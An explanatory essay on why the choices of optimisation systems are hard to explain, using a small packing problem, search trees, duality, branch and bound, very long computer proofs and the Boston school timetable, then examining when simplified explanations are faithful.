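# Why optimised AI decisions are hard to explain, and how to tell whether a simplified explanation is faithful

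## What does an optimising system do, and what would explain its choice?

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best option among those that a set of rules allows. Electricity companies use it to schedule power stations, hospitals to plan staff and appointments, and factories to set each day's production. Programs that play chess or plan a robot's movements similarly compare courses of action by working out where each could lead. In each case, a computer compares far more alternatives than a person could and returns the best one it finds, usually without an explanation.

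Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It developed around machine-learning models, such as image classifiers, whose workings consist of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In optimisation, by contrast, people write the problem themselves and can read every line of it. *Interpretable Optimization* (Lumbreras and Ciller, 2025), a review of the subject, describes the model as transparent but the link from the model to the solution as opaque. An engineer may understand every equation behind a plan for new power lines and still be unable to tell which line relieves congestion and which supports new renewable generation. One reason to study the problem, according to *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (2025), is that decision-makers may ignore even the best solution if they see the process as a black box.

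### A small packing problem

A bag can carry 10 kg. Item A is worth 10 and weighs 6 kg. Items B and C are worth 7 each and weigh 5 kg each. Which items should go in?

The objective is the quantity to make as large (or, in other problems, as small) as possible, here the total value of the load. The weight limit is a constraint, meaning a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. A feasible solution is one that meets all the constraints, whether or not it is any good (an empty bag is feasible). The optimum is the feasible solution with the best objective value. Three items allow only eight loads:

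| Load | Weight (kg) | Value | Feasible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| B and C | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| A and B | 11 | 17 | No |
| A and C | 11 | 17 | No |
| A, B and C | 16 | 24 | No |

The optimum is B and C, worth 14 together. Item A is left out, although it has the highest value of the three and the highest value per kilogram (about 1.67, against 1.4 for B and C). Someone who packs the most attractive item first takes A, has 4 kg of room left, can't fit either of the others, and ends with 10. A is left out because it takes up room that B and C need, and no score computed from A alone can reflect that.

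Let a, b and c each equal 1 if the corresponding item is packed and 0 if it is not. The task is to maximise 10a + 7b + 7c subject to 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10. Because items can't be split, this is an integer problem, which means that some of the choices must be whole numbers.

An optimiser is any system that picks a solution by comparing alternatives on an objective. Exact optimisers guarantee that no better solution exists. Approximate optimisers need only a way to score each candidate, but Lumbreras and Ciller note that they generally cannot guarantee that they have found the best one. One example is a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates out of the better old ones.

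### Choosing by looking ahead

Many decisions come in sequence, so an early choice matters mostly for what it makes possible later. A search tree records the options and consequences that a search has examined. Each node stands for a situation and each branch for an option. The packing problem can be drawn as a tree in which the options are to take or leave A, then B, then C, and every path ends in one of the eight loads.

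In a game against an opponent, the classic rule for choosing a move is minimax. A player assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the player, and chooses the move whose worst reply does the least damage. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrated this with one move and one reply. White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine resulting positions, each scored higher the better it is for White. Black's best replies leave White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. If another of the positions behind the second move scored +20, White would still play the first, because Black would never allow that position. A full explanation of White's move therefore has to cover many replies that nobody will play.

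A program cannot follow a whole game of chess this way. Shannon put the number of variations from the opening position at about 10^120. Instead, the program looks a few moves ahead and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Shannon's example counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. Shannon described the sizes of those corrections as a rough estimate, but they can decide a close choice. A person who asks why the program made a move may therefore be asking where these numbers came from.

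Monte Carlo tree search gets by without examining every reply. It grows its tree through repeated trials and spends more of them on promising branches. Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, set out the standard version, in which each trial has four steps:

1. Select. The program walks down the tree from the top. At each node it follows the branch with the highest v + C × √(ln N / n). Here v is the average result of past trials through that branch, n is the number of those trials (the branch's visit count) and N is the visit count of the node above. C is a constant that the designer tunes.
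2. Expand. On reaching a node with an untried option, the program adds that option to the tree.
3. Evaluate. From the new node it plays on to the end with random or partly random moves, and records the result: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw.
4. Back up. It carries the result back to every node on the path, raising each visit count by one and updating each average.

The first term of the formula favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches with few visits. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the move with the highest average result.

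*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which replaces the random games of the third step with a neural network that estimates the outcome directly from the position. The same network gives each move a probability that steers the selection. AlphaZero did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its search tree is much smaller than Stockfish's, but much of the reason for a move is in the network and is not recorded in the tree.

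The packing problem shows how much the numbers in such a tree depend on how the search ran. The result of a trial is the value of the finished load. Any trial that takes A ends at 10, since nothing else fits. A random trial that leaves A out ends at 14, 7, 7 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 7. So early trials tend to favour A, the wrong choice. More trials correct this, because under "leave A" the search gradually concentrates on taking B and then C, and the average there climbs towards 14.

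How soon that happens depends on C. Suppose each branch has had one trial, with results of 10 for taking A and 7 for leaving it. With C set to 10, the formula sends the fourth trial back to "leave A". With C set to 1, every trial goes to A until about 9,750 trials have been run. Results here run up to 14, but in games they usually lie between −1 and +1, so a smaller C is enough. A search with C at 1 that stopped after 5,000 trials would pack A, and its record would correctly show 4,999 visits to A, with an average value of 10.

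Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the method converges on the right answer given unlimited time, but real searches stop early. They add that users may see only the chosen action, or counts and averages like the ones above, and that neither explains why the alternatives lost. One of their examples comes from FrozenLake, a toy problem in which an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. For one decision, the tree gave Left an average value of −0.733 over 363 visits, against −0.761 for Right and −0.789 for Down. Left has the best average, but the three numbers do not show why Right is worse.

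### The model, the solution and the process

Someone who finds B and C in the bag and asks "why?" may be asking about the model, the solution or the process. A question about the model could be why the limit is 10 kg, or why A is worth 10. A question about the solution could be why B and C are better than the other loads, and one about the process could be how the system arrived at them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, make similar distinctions for planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal. A planning system can explain the problem description it started from, the characteristics of the plan it produced, or the steps of its algorithm.

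For the packing problem, the answers have almost nothing in common. An answer about the model might be that the bag's handles tear above 10 kg and that the values are the prices the items will sell for. Searching can't produce this information, because it has to come from whoever wrote the problem.

An answer about the solution would be a proof that B and C make the best load. Any load with A has 4 kg to spare, which is too little for either B or C, so it is worth 10. Without A, the best load is B and C, worth 14. This proof is complete and a reader can check it in a few seconds, but proofs for problems of realistic size can be far too long for anyone to read.

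An explanation of the process depends on which program made the choice. One program may have listed all eight loads, thrown out the three that are too heavy and kept the most valuable of the rest. Another may have run a tree search with C at 10. Both can choose B and C, and the reason for that solution is the same, even though the programs took quite different steps to reach it.

The explanation a person needs depends on what they are missing. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) traces questions about a plan to two sources: the user's picture of the problem differs from the system's, or the user cannot carry out the reasoning. For example, a user who believes the bag holds 11 kg will think the right load is A with B or C, worth 17, and the proof above will seem wrong to them until someone mentions the real limit. A user who knows the limit but has not noticed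 that A leaves no room for either B or C needs the proof, and would learn nothing from being told the limit again.

A process answer, which retells the steps of the algorithm, is the easiest explanation for a computer to produce and often the least useful. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue in *Explainable Planning* that people generally don't want this when they ask for an explanation, even in plain language. Nor do they want "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of any sensible action. They want a piece of information that the system must have and they lack. The paper gives the example of a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network would have no flexibility left to make the change by the evening peak, so the planner made it while demand was light. An operator can learn this about the network without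 knowing how the planner searches.

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues accordingly treat explanations of the algorithm as a debugging aid for developers, not as something for end users. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keeps the same division, because one can evaluate a solution's properties independently of the method that found it. This is right for the packing problem, where anybody can compare 14 with 10, but less convincing when the comparison is too large for the user to make. The user then has to trust that the solution is the best one, so it matters a great deal whether the method was exact or stopped before ruling out a better solution, as the tree search did when it settled on A after 5,000 trials.

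Lumbreras and Ciller give practical reasons for wanting each kind of answer, though they do not sort them this way. Their clearest example of the need for answers about the solution is a factory worker who wants to know why today's production plan follows type A when yesterday's followed type B. To anticipate overtime or weekend shifts, the worker needs to know what changed, for instance that one product now matters more than another. A description of the solver will not help with this.

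Lumbreras and Ciller's examples from public life mostly concern the model. Governments that divide a budget have to justify the legal mandates and regional priorities that went into the calculation. Local communities and environmental groups have delayed SuedLink, a transmission line meant to carry wind power from northern to southern Germany, over concerns about the landscape, property values and health. Lumbreras and Ciller use such cases to show the consequences of poor explanation, but the cases do not establish that better explanation would have helped. The objections were about what a plan should take into account, so a proof that the route was the cheapest would hardly have answered them.

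Process also matters because solvers rarely work on the problem as people wrote it. Before the search begins, a stage called presolve deletes or merges constraints. Lumbreras and Ciller give the example of minimising 3x + 2y, where x and y cannot be negative, subject to x + y ≤ 2, x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4. Any values that meet the first constraint also meet the other two, so presolve drops those two. (The minimum is 0, at x = y = 0, so even x + y ≤ 2 does not affect the answer.) A manager who reads the model sees three constraints and may suppose that all three shaped the decision. Deleting redundant constraints does not change the result, but Lumbreras and Ciller warn that such changes can make it harder to relate the simplified problem to the original decision.

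### Short accounts, faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does, or how the system does it, on the question asked. It is plausible if people find it convincing. The explanation "B and C went in because they offer the most value per kilogram" is false, but it could convince many people.

When the full reason for a decision is too long, people get a short account instead. One common kind is an attribution, which scores each input, item or constraint by its share of the credit for the result. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the problem that would have produced a different decision. For example, if the bag had held 11 kg, A would have gone in. A similar kind starts from the option the user had in mind. The method in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*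 (2025), for example, takes the user's preferred scenario, requires it to lead to a better result than the optimum, and looks for the reasons why no solution can satisfy both.

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex system. Lumbreras and a different group of co-workers built one for scheduling power stations. It is a branching set of rules that also indicates which generators should take up a small increase in demand. The remaining kind is a summary in words, which a language model can now write on request. A readable summary may still not explain the decision. According to *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025), existing methods for explaining optimised decisions often just summarise the outcome and leave out the reasons for it.

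## Why can the reason for the best choice be too long to check?

One sum shows that B and C fit in the bag, and another gives their value. To show that they are the best load, we also have to show that none of the other seven loads both fits and is worth more.

The number of possible loads doubles with each extra item. Thirty items allow about a billion loads, and 100 items allow about 10^30. A computer that examined a billion loads a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine every possible load for 100 items, although it could confirm almost instantly that any one load stays within the limit.

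Sometimes a short argument covers all the alternatives at once. A certificate is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that produced it. A load worth 14 is the certificate for the claim that some load is worth 14. The claim that no load is worth more needs a different kind of evidence, which may be two lines long or fill many disks.

### A proof made of prices

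If the packer could cut items up, 0.8 of B would weigh 4 kg and be worth 5.6. The problem would then be a linear program, which means the objective and the constraints are weighted sums and the quantities can be fractions. The best load would be all of A and 0.8 of B, worth 15.6.

To prove that nothing beats 15.6, imagine charging 1.4 for each kilogram of space. B and C weigh 5 kg each, so each costs 7, exactly what it is worth. A costs 8.4 and is worth 10, a surplus of 1.6. The value of any load is therefore the charge for its weight plus 1.6 for A, or for whatever fraction of A is in it:

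10a + 7b + 7c = 1.4 × (6a + 5b + 5c) + 1.6a

The expression in brackets is the weight of the load, which is at most 10, and *a* is at most 1. So no load is worth more than 1.4 × 10 + 1.6 = 15.6. This argument covers infinitely many loads, and a reader can check it with basic arithmetic.

Other prices give valid but weaker bounds. At 1 per kilogram, the three items have surpluses of 4, 2 and 2, and the bound is 10 + 8 = 18. At 2 per kilogram, no item has a surplus and the bound is 20. Finding the prices that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, whenever a linear program has an optimum, the lowest bound equals the optimal value. Every such program therefore has a complete proof of optimality, with one number for each constraint. (The 1.4 is also a shadow price, the rate at which the best value changes when a constraint is slightly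 loosened, and people often use such prices as explanations.) A power schedule with a million constraints needs a million of these numbers. Nobody would read them all, but a computer can check them quickly, because the list grows with the size of the problem and not with the number of alternatives.

Real items can't be cut. The bound of 15.6 still holds, since forbidding cuts only removes options, but the best load of whole items is worth 14. The prices can't rule out a load worth 15, and no other prices on the same constraints give a tighter bound. In this problem a reader can rule it out by noticing that 10, 7 and 7 can add up to 14 or 17 but nothing in between. That check usually fails with 100 items of assorted values, because some combination will add up to almost any total.

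### Branch and bound

The standard exact method for integer problems is called branch and bound. It first solves the problem as if items could be cut. If the answer does cut an item, the method makes two smaller problems, one with that item in the bag and one with it left out, and treats each in the same way. It abandons a branch that has no feasible solution, or whose bound is no better than the best whole load found so far. The packing problem takes nine nodes:

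| Node | Fixed so far | Best load if the rest can be cut | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | A and 0.8 of B, worth 15.6 | Split on B |
| 2 | B in | B and 5/6 of A, worth 15.33 | Split on A |
| 3 | B in, A out | B and C, worth 14 | Best whole load so far |
| 4 | B in, A in | None | Too heavy at 11 kg |
| 5 | B out | A and 0.8 of C, worth 15.6 | Split on C |
| 6 | B out, C out | A, worth 10 | Cannot beat 14 |
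| 7 | B out, C in | C and 5/6 of A, worth 15.33 | Split on A |
| 8 | B out, C in, A out | C, worth 7 | Cannot beat 14 |
| 9 | B out, C in, A in | None | Too heavy at 11 kg |

The finished tree is a certificate. Its branches end at nodes 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, which together cover all eight loads. A checker needs to confirm only that these nodes cover every load and that none of them allows more than 14.

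A program that runs out of time can still report how far its answer could be from the best. After node 4, the best load found is B and C, worth 14, and the remaining branch cannot exceed 15.6, so B and C are guaranteed to be within 1.6 of the best. Practical solvers report this difference as the gap. The tree search in the previous section that chose A after 5,000 trials could not provide such a guarantee.

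Checking nine nodes is no less work than checking all eight loads. The method saves work on larger problems, where one bound can rule out millions of loads, but how much it saves depends on the order of the splits. If the program splits on A first, it needs only seven nodes.

Branch and bound can also need a huge number of steps on problems that look trivial. In a variant of a textbook example, a bag holds 31 kg, and there are 31 identical items that each weigh 2 kg and are worth 2. Fifteen items weigh 30 kg and a sixteenth won't fit, so the best value is 30. Branch and bound finds a load worth 30 straight away, but then has to rule out 31, the value of 15 and a half items. Whichever items it decides on first, its upper bound stays at 31 until it has put 16 items in the bag or left 16 out. In its plain form, the method needs just over 1.2 billion nodes to finish.

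A modern solver would avoid this long search. It can divide the weight limit by 2 to get "at most 15.5 items", round that down to 15, and finish at the first node. So the 1.2 billion nodes correctly prove a result that can also be proved in one sentence. The length of a certificate depends on which steps the proof may use and whether anybody finds the ones that make it short.

### When there is a short reason

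The original bag has a short reason as well: A fits with neither B nor C. In symbols, a + b ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. Every feasible whole load obeys these two constraints, but A with 0.8 of B does not. Solvers look for constraints of this type, called cuts, because they remove fractional answers without removing any whole ones. Putting a price of 7 on each gives

10a + 7b + 7c = 7(a + b) + 7(a + c) − 4a ≤ 14

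This proves that 14 is the optimum without any branching.

Such a reason probably does not always exist. The argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. A certificate counts as short if its length is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a load worth at least 15?" is in NP, because a load worth that much proves a "yes". coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and choosing whole items for a bag is NP-hard. If every optimal load had a short proof that nothing beats it, every "no" to the question about loads would have a short certificate, and NP and coNP would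 be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If so, some packing problems have optimal loads with no short proof, whatever the proof method.

This statement concerns the worst cases in an endless family of problems, so the proof for a particular factory schedule may still be short, and solvers prove many large schedules optimal. Packing a bag with a single weight limit is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With 100 items, weights in whole kilograms and a limit of 1,000 kg, a program can add the items one at a time and record the best value for every limit from 0 to 1,000. The resulting table has about 100,000 entries, and a checker can confirm each one from at most two earlier entries. The table counts as a short certificate in complexity theory, but a person would have to read a few thousand pages of numbers to check it.

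### Proofs that people cannot follow

A problem in pure mathematics shows how long a certificate can get. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the whole numbers cannot be divided into two parts so that neither contains a complete triple. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

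To prove the result for 7,824, it is enough to write down one division that works, which a computer can check in a second, but the proof for 7,825 has to rule out every division. Heule and colleagues gave each number a yes-or-no variable for the part it belongs to, and turned each triple into two conditions, that its members are not all in the first part and that they are not all in the second. They split the problem into a million cases, and each of those into thousands more. They then used a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that meet a list of conditions, to show that no case has a solution. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processors.

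The solver also produced a proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes. Each line adds or deletes a condition, under rules that guarantee a solvable problem stays solvable, and the proof ends in a contradiction. Even compressed to 14 terabytes, it was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of instructions that anyone can use to regenerate it. Regenerating the proof takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking it takes another 16,000.

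A separate team repeated the check with a program that had itself been proved correct. According to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), the team's more detailed version of the proof filled 389 terabytes. Confirming that the million cases cover every possibility took 12 minutes, and confirming that each of them fails took 2,608 days of processor time. This leaves little doubt about the calculation, but the check cannot show whether the conditions given to the solver express the original question correctly. To judge that, a person has to read the 19-line program that generated the conditions.

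Heule and colleagues call proofs of this sort "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they also give a reason that fits in a few lines. The two parts are interchangeable, so they put 2,520 in the first part. Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 then has 5,180 and 5,865 in the first part, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², 7,825 cannot join either part.

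This explanation is satisfying, and a reader can check both equations with a calculator. But it is short because it leaves out the long computation showing that those four numbers always fall where they do, so the reader has to take the word "every" on trust.

Chess endgames are much closer to everyday decisions, since the question is which move to play. An endgame table lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with the result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards, starting from all checkmate positions, then finding those where one move gives checkmate, then those where the defender cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on. Checking a single entry is easy. A position is a win in 40 moves if some move leads to a position that the table correctly marks as lost in 39, and no move leads to a faster win.

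The longest wins in chess endgames are far longer than people can plan. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the record as 262 moves with six pieces on the board and 549 with seven. With eight pieces and no pawns, the longest win that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found takes 584 moves.

The 262-move win has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. Only one first move wins, a king move that attacks nothing. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* quotes the commentator Helmut Conrady: "Only the chess god Caissa knows why". In one stretch White has to find ten accurate moves in a row, and any mistake lets Black draw. The table does contain a complete answer to "why this move?", because it shows that every other move lets Black draw and gives the replies that prove it. But the commentator lacks a pattern that would let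 a person predict the move or find the next one. People have extracted such patterns from the tables for some simpler endings (the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books based on the tables).

### Hard to find, quick to check

A long search can end in a short proof. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerned maps that take a point with several coordinates to another point using polynomials, which are sums of products of the coordinates. The conjecture was that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July 2026, a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable, showed that this is false.

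Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be inverted. A patient reader can confirm this using only arithmetic with fractions. The other half of the check is to show that the map's Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. A longer but routine calculation gives −2. The map became public on July 20, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day.

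The calculation is short because the claim is that something exists, like the claim that some load is worth 14. But it doesn't show why the map works. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out. Tao says this looks like "a massive miracle" when the map is simply written down, and makes it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

An explanation followed almost immediately. The map is equivalent to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. The construction also needs a particular curved space to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this with coordinates but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez,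 Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different approach and found simple properties that explain which products of coordinates appear in the map, but they could not explain the numbers multiplying those products.

A person can check every step of a result and still not understand it. Checking is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the conjecture is true, but an algebraist who wants to know whether the same construction works in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open, needs the explanation.

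### Kinds of opacity

People call all of these cases opaque, along with others that have different causes. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical training to read code or mathematics. And some systems are so large, and work in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

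The packing problem can be opaque in each of these ways. If a courier company reveals that it packed B and C but withholds the weights, it can fix this by publishing them. A customer who has the weights but cannot read 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10 needs someone to put it into words. Neither remedy would help much with a tree of 1.2 billion nodes. The distinction matters because an organisation can say that its system is too complex to explain when it has simply not published the objective.

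*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) offers a more exact definition of the opacity that comes from scale. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. Such a process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys argued that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every step.

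Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this depends on what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each year, there may be few enough for a scientist to know them all. If they are single additions, there are far too many, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The bag with 31 identical items supports this objection. No one could read all 1.2 billion nodes of the search, so it is about as opaque as a process can be. But the answer can be justified without any of those nodes, because fifteen items leave 1 kg of capacity and another item needs 2 kg.

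One repair, which Beisbart credits to Durán and Formanek, is to call a process opaque if people cannot check by hand that it is correct. The idea goes back to the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's discussion of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, so Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not survey it. Paul Teller replied that they had surveyed it, with a computer's help. On Teller's view, the Pythagorean proof is surveyable too, if people are content to let a program check it for them.

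Beisbart considers the hand-checking test too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for people to know and understand why its results arise. This definition fits the mathematical cases better, because the Jacobian counterexample passed the hand-checking test on the day of its release and was still a mystery. However, Beisbart's definition sets no fixed threshold for opacity. Understanding comes in degrees, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and disagree about whether it is opaque.

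All of these accounts measure opacity against what people can know, check or understand. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not depend on the limits or training of the person looking. Proof length offers some support for this view, because the shortest proof that a load is optimal, in a given proof system, has the same length whoever reads it. But whether that proof is too long to check depends on the reader, and a computer can easily check a table of 100,000 entries.

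### Boston's school start times

In December 2017, Boston's public schools announced new start times that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked out by computer. Parents protested, and the district shelved the changes. The case is a well-known example of people rejecting an optimised decision. Did the length of the reason contribute to the rejection?

The reason was certainly long, because a district with 100 schools and three possible start times would have about 5 × 10^47 timetables to choose from, and the cost of each depends on how well buses can finish one school's run in time for another's. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin described their method in the journal *PNAS* in 2019. It balances transport costs against other aims, such as later starts for teenagers, and uses local search, which starts with one timetable and keeps making changes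 that improve it. Local search can find very good solutions, but it does not produce a bound like the 15.6 for the bag. The district could compare its timetable with others the program had tried, but the search itself gave it no certificate that nothing better existed.

But even a perfect certificate would not answer most of the objections to such changes. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that parents in other communities with similar plans worried about after-school activities, transport and meal times. Those are objections to the outcome, or to an objective that gives family routines too little weight. Bertsimas said that it is "hard to see the big picture" when the effect on one's own children is bad. That may be so, but a parent can also see it, accept that the timetable is the cheapest, and still think that the district should have spent more on buses.

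A missing certificate matters when a parent makes a different complaint: "You could have kept our school's start time and changed another's at the same cost." The district could keep that school's time fixed, run the search again and publish the best timetable it found. If that timetable was no worse than the chosen one, it would prove the parent right. If it was worse, the parent would still not know whether a longer search would have found a better one. Only a lower bound on the cost of every timetable that keeps the school's time could settle that.

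The same team's software also produced the district's bus routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, Boston used the routing algorithm two years running, and in the summer of 2017 it cut the bus fleet by 7%. Parents could not check that these routes were the best possible, just as they could not check the start times. But a different route usually changes a child's morning by a few minutes, while a new start time can upset a family's working day. The two decisions differ in other ways too, so a checkable reason might still have helped. Even so, the comparison counts against the idea that people reject a decision simply because they cannot check it.

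## When is a simplified explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

Whether a simplified explanation of a decision is faithful depends on the system it describes, the question it answers, the range of cases it covers and how much error people will accept. If any of these changes, a faithful explanation can become unfaithful even if its wording stays the same.

In the packing problem, A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7. Suppose somebody explains the optimiser by saying, "It goes through the items in order of value per kilogram and packs each one that still fits." The table compares this rule with the optimiser for every whole-kilogram limit from 0 to 16. B and C are interchangeable, so the table uses B where only one of them fits.

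| Weight limit (kg) | Best load | Load under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | B | B |
| 6 to 9 | A | A |
| 10 | B and C | A |
| 11 to 15 | A and B | A and B |
| 16 | A, B and C | A, B and C |

The rule gives the right load for 16 of the 17 limits, or 94%, so it is a faithful description of how the load varies with the limit if 10% error is allowed. But it can't explain why A is missing from the 10 kg bag, because 10 kg is the one limit for which it gives the wrong load.

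Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is meant to answer. US law requires lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant their "principal reasons", but that phrase is unclear. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally assigns 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either short history or heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice is faithful about which factors have the largest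 shares of the score, but not about which single correction would help most. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would therefore have no reason to check it.

### Behaviour and process

An explanation can be faithful to a system's behaviour (what it does) or to its process (how it does it). "B and C make the most valuable load that fits" is faithful to the behaviour of both packing programs, the one that lists every load and the one that runs a tree search. "It compared all eight loads" is faithful only to the process of the program that lists every load.

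Cynthia Rudin gives a more serious example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in US data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Rudin can claim only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

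Someone can also know the right procedure and still predict the wrong load. For example, they might know that a program lists every load and keeps the most valuable one that fits, but wrongly think the limit is 11 kg.

### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers who study language-processing systems had no agreed definition of faithfulness. These researchers had instead devised tests that rested on three assumptions.

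The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption justifies judging an explanation by how well it reproduces a system's outputs. The two packing programs are a counterexample, since they reach the same answer by different steps. Matching outputs are therefore evidence that an explanation captures what a system does, but only weak evidence that it captures how the system does it.

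According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So an explanation should stay much the same when the input and output barely change. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail at a boundary. If A weighed exactly 10 kg, it would fit in the bag but lose to B and C on value. At 10.1 kg, it would not fit. The problem has hardly changed and the load is the same, but the reason for leaving A out is different.

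Heat maps, which colour each word or pixel by its importance, depend on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and it usually fails in optimisation. For example, when a system chooses what to pack in a bag, whether one item is worth adding depends on what is already in there.

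Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They don't accept better decisions by users as evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlighting doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer. But excluding human judgement seems too strict for optimisation, where anyone can check that A leaves 4 kg and that B and C each need 5 without knowing anything about the program.

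Jacovi and Goldberg's main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation leaves information out, so it must differ from the system on some inputs. Researchers can nearly always find such an input, and many papers had declared a method unfaithful after finding one. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task (film reviews, say, but not question answering) or region of inputs. They left open how to measure this.

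### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin starts from the same loss of information and reaches a much harsher conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that is right in every case computes the same function as the system, so it could replace the system.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the system must therefore be wrong in some cases.
3. The user cannot tell which cases those are.
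4. So the user cannot trust the explanation, or the system behind it.

Rudin points out that an explanation agreeing with the system 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using models that people can read directly. She would call approximate explanations of other models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead.

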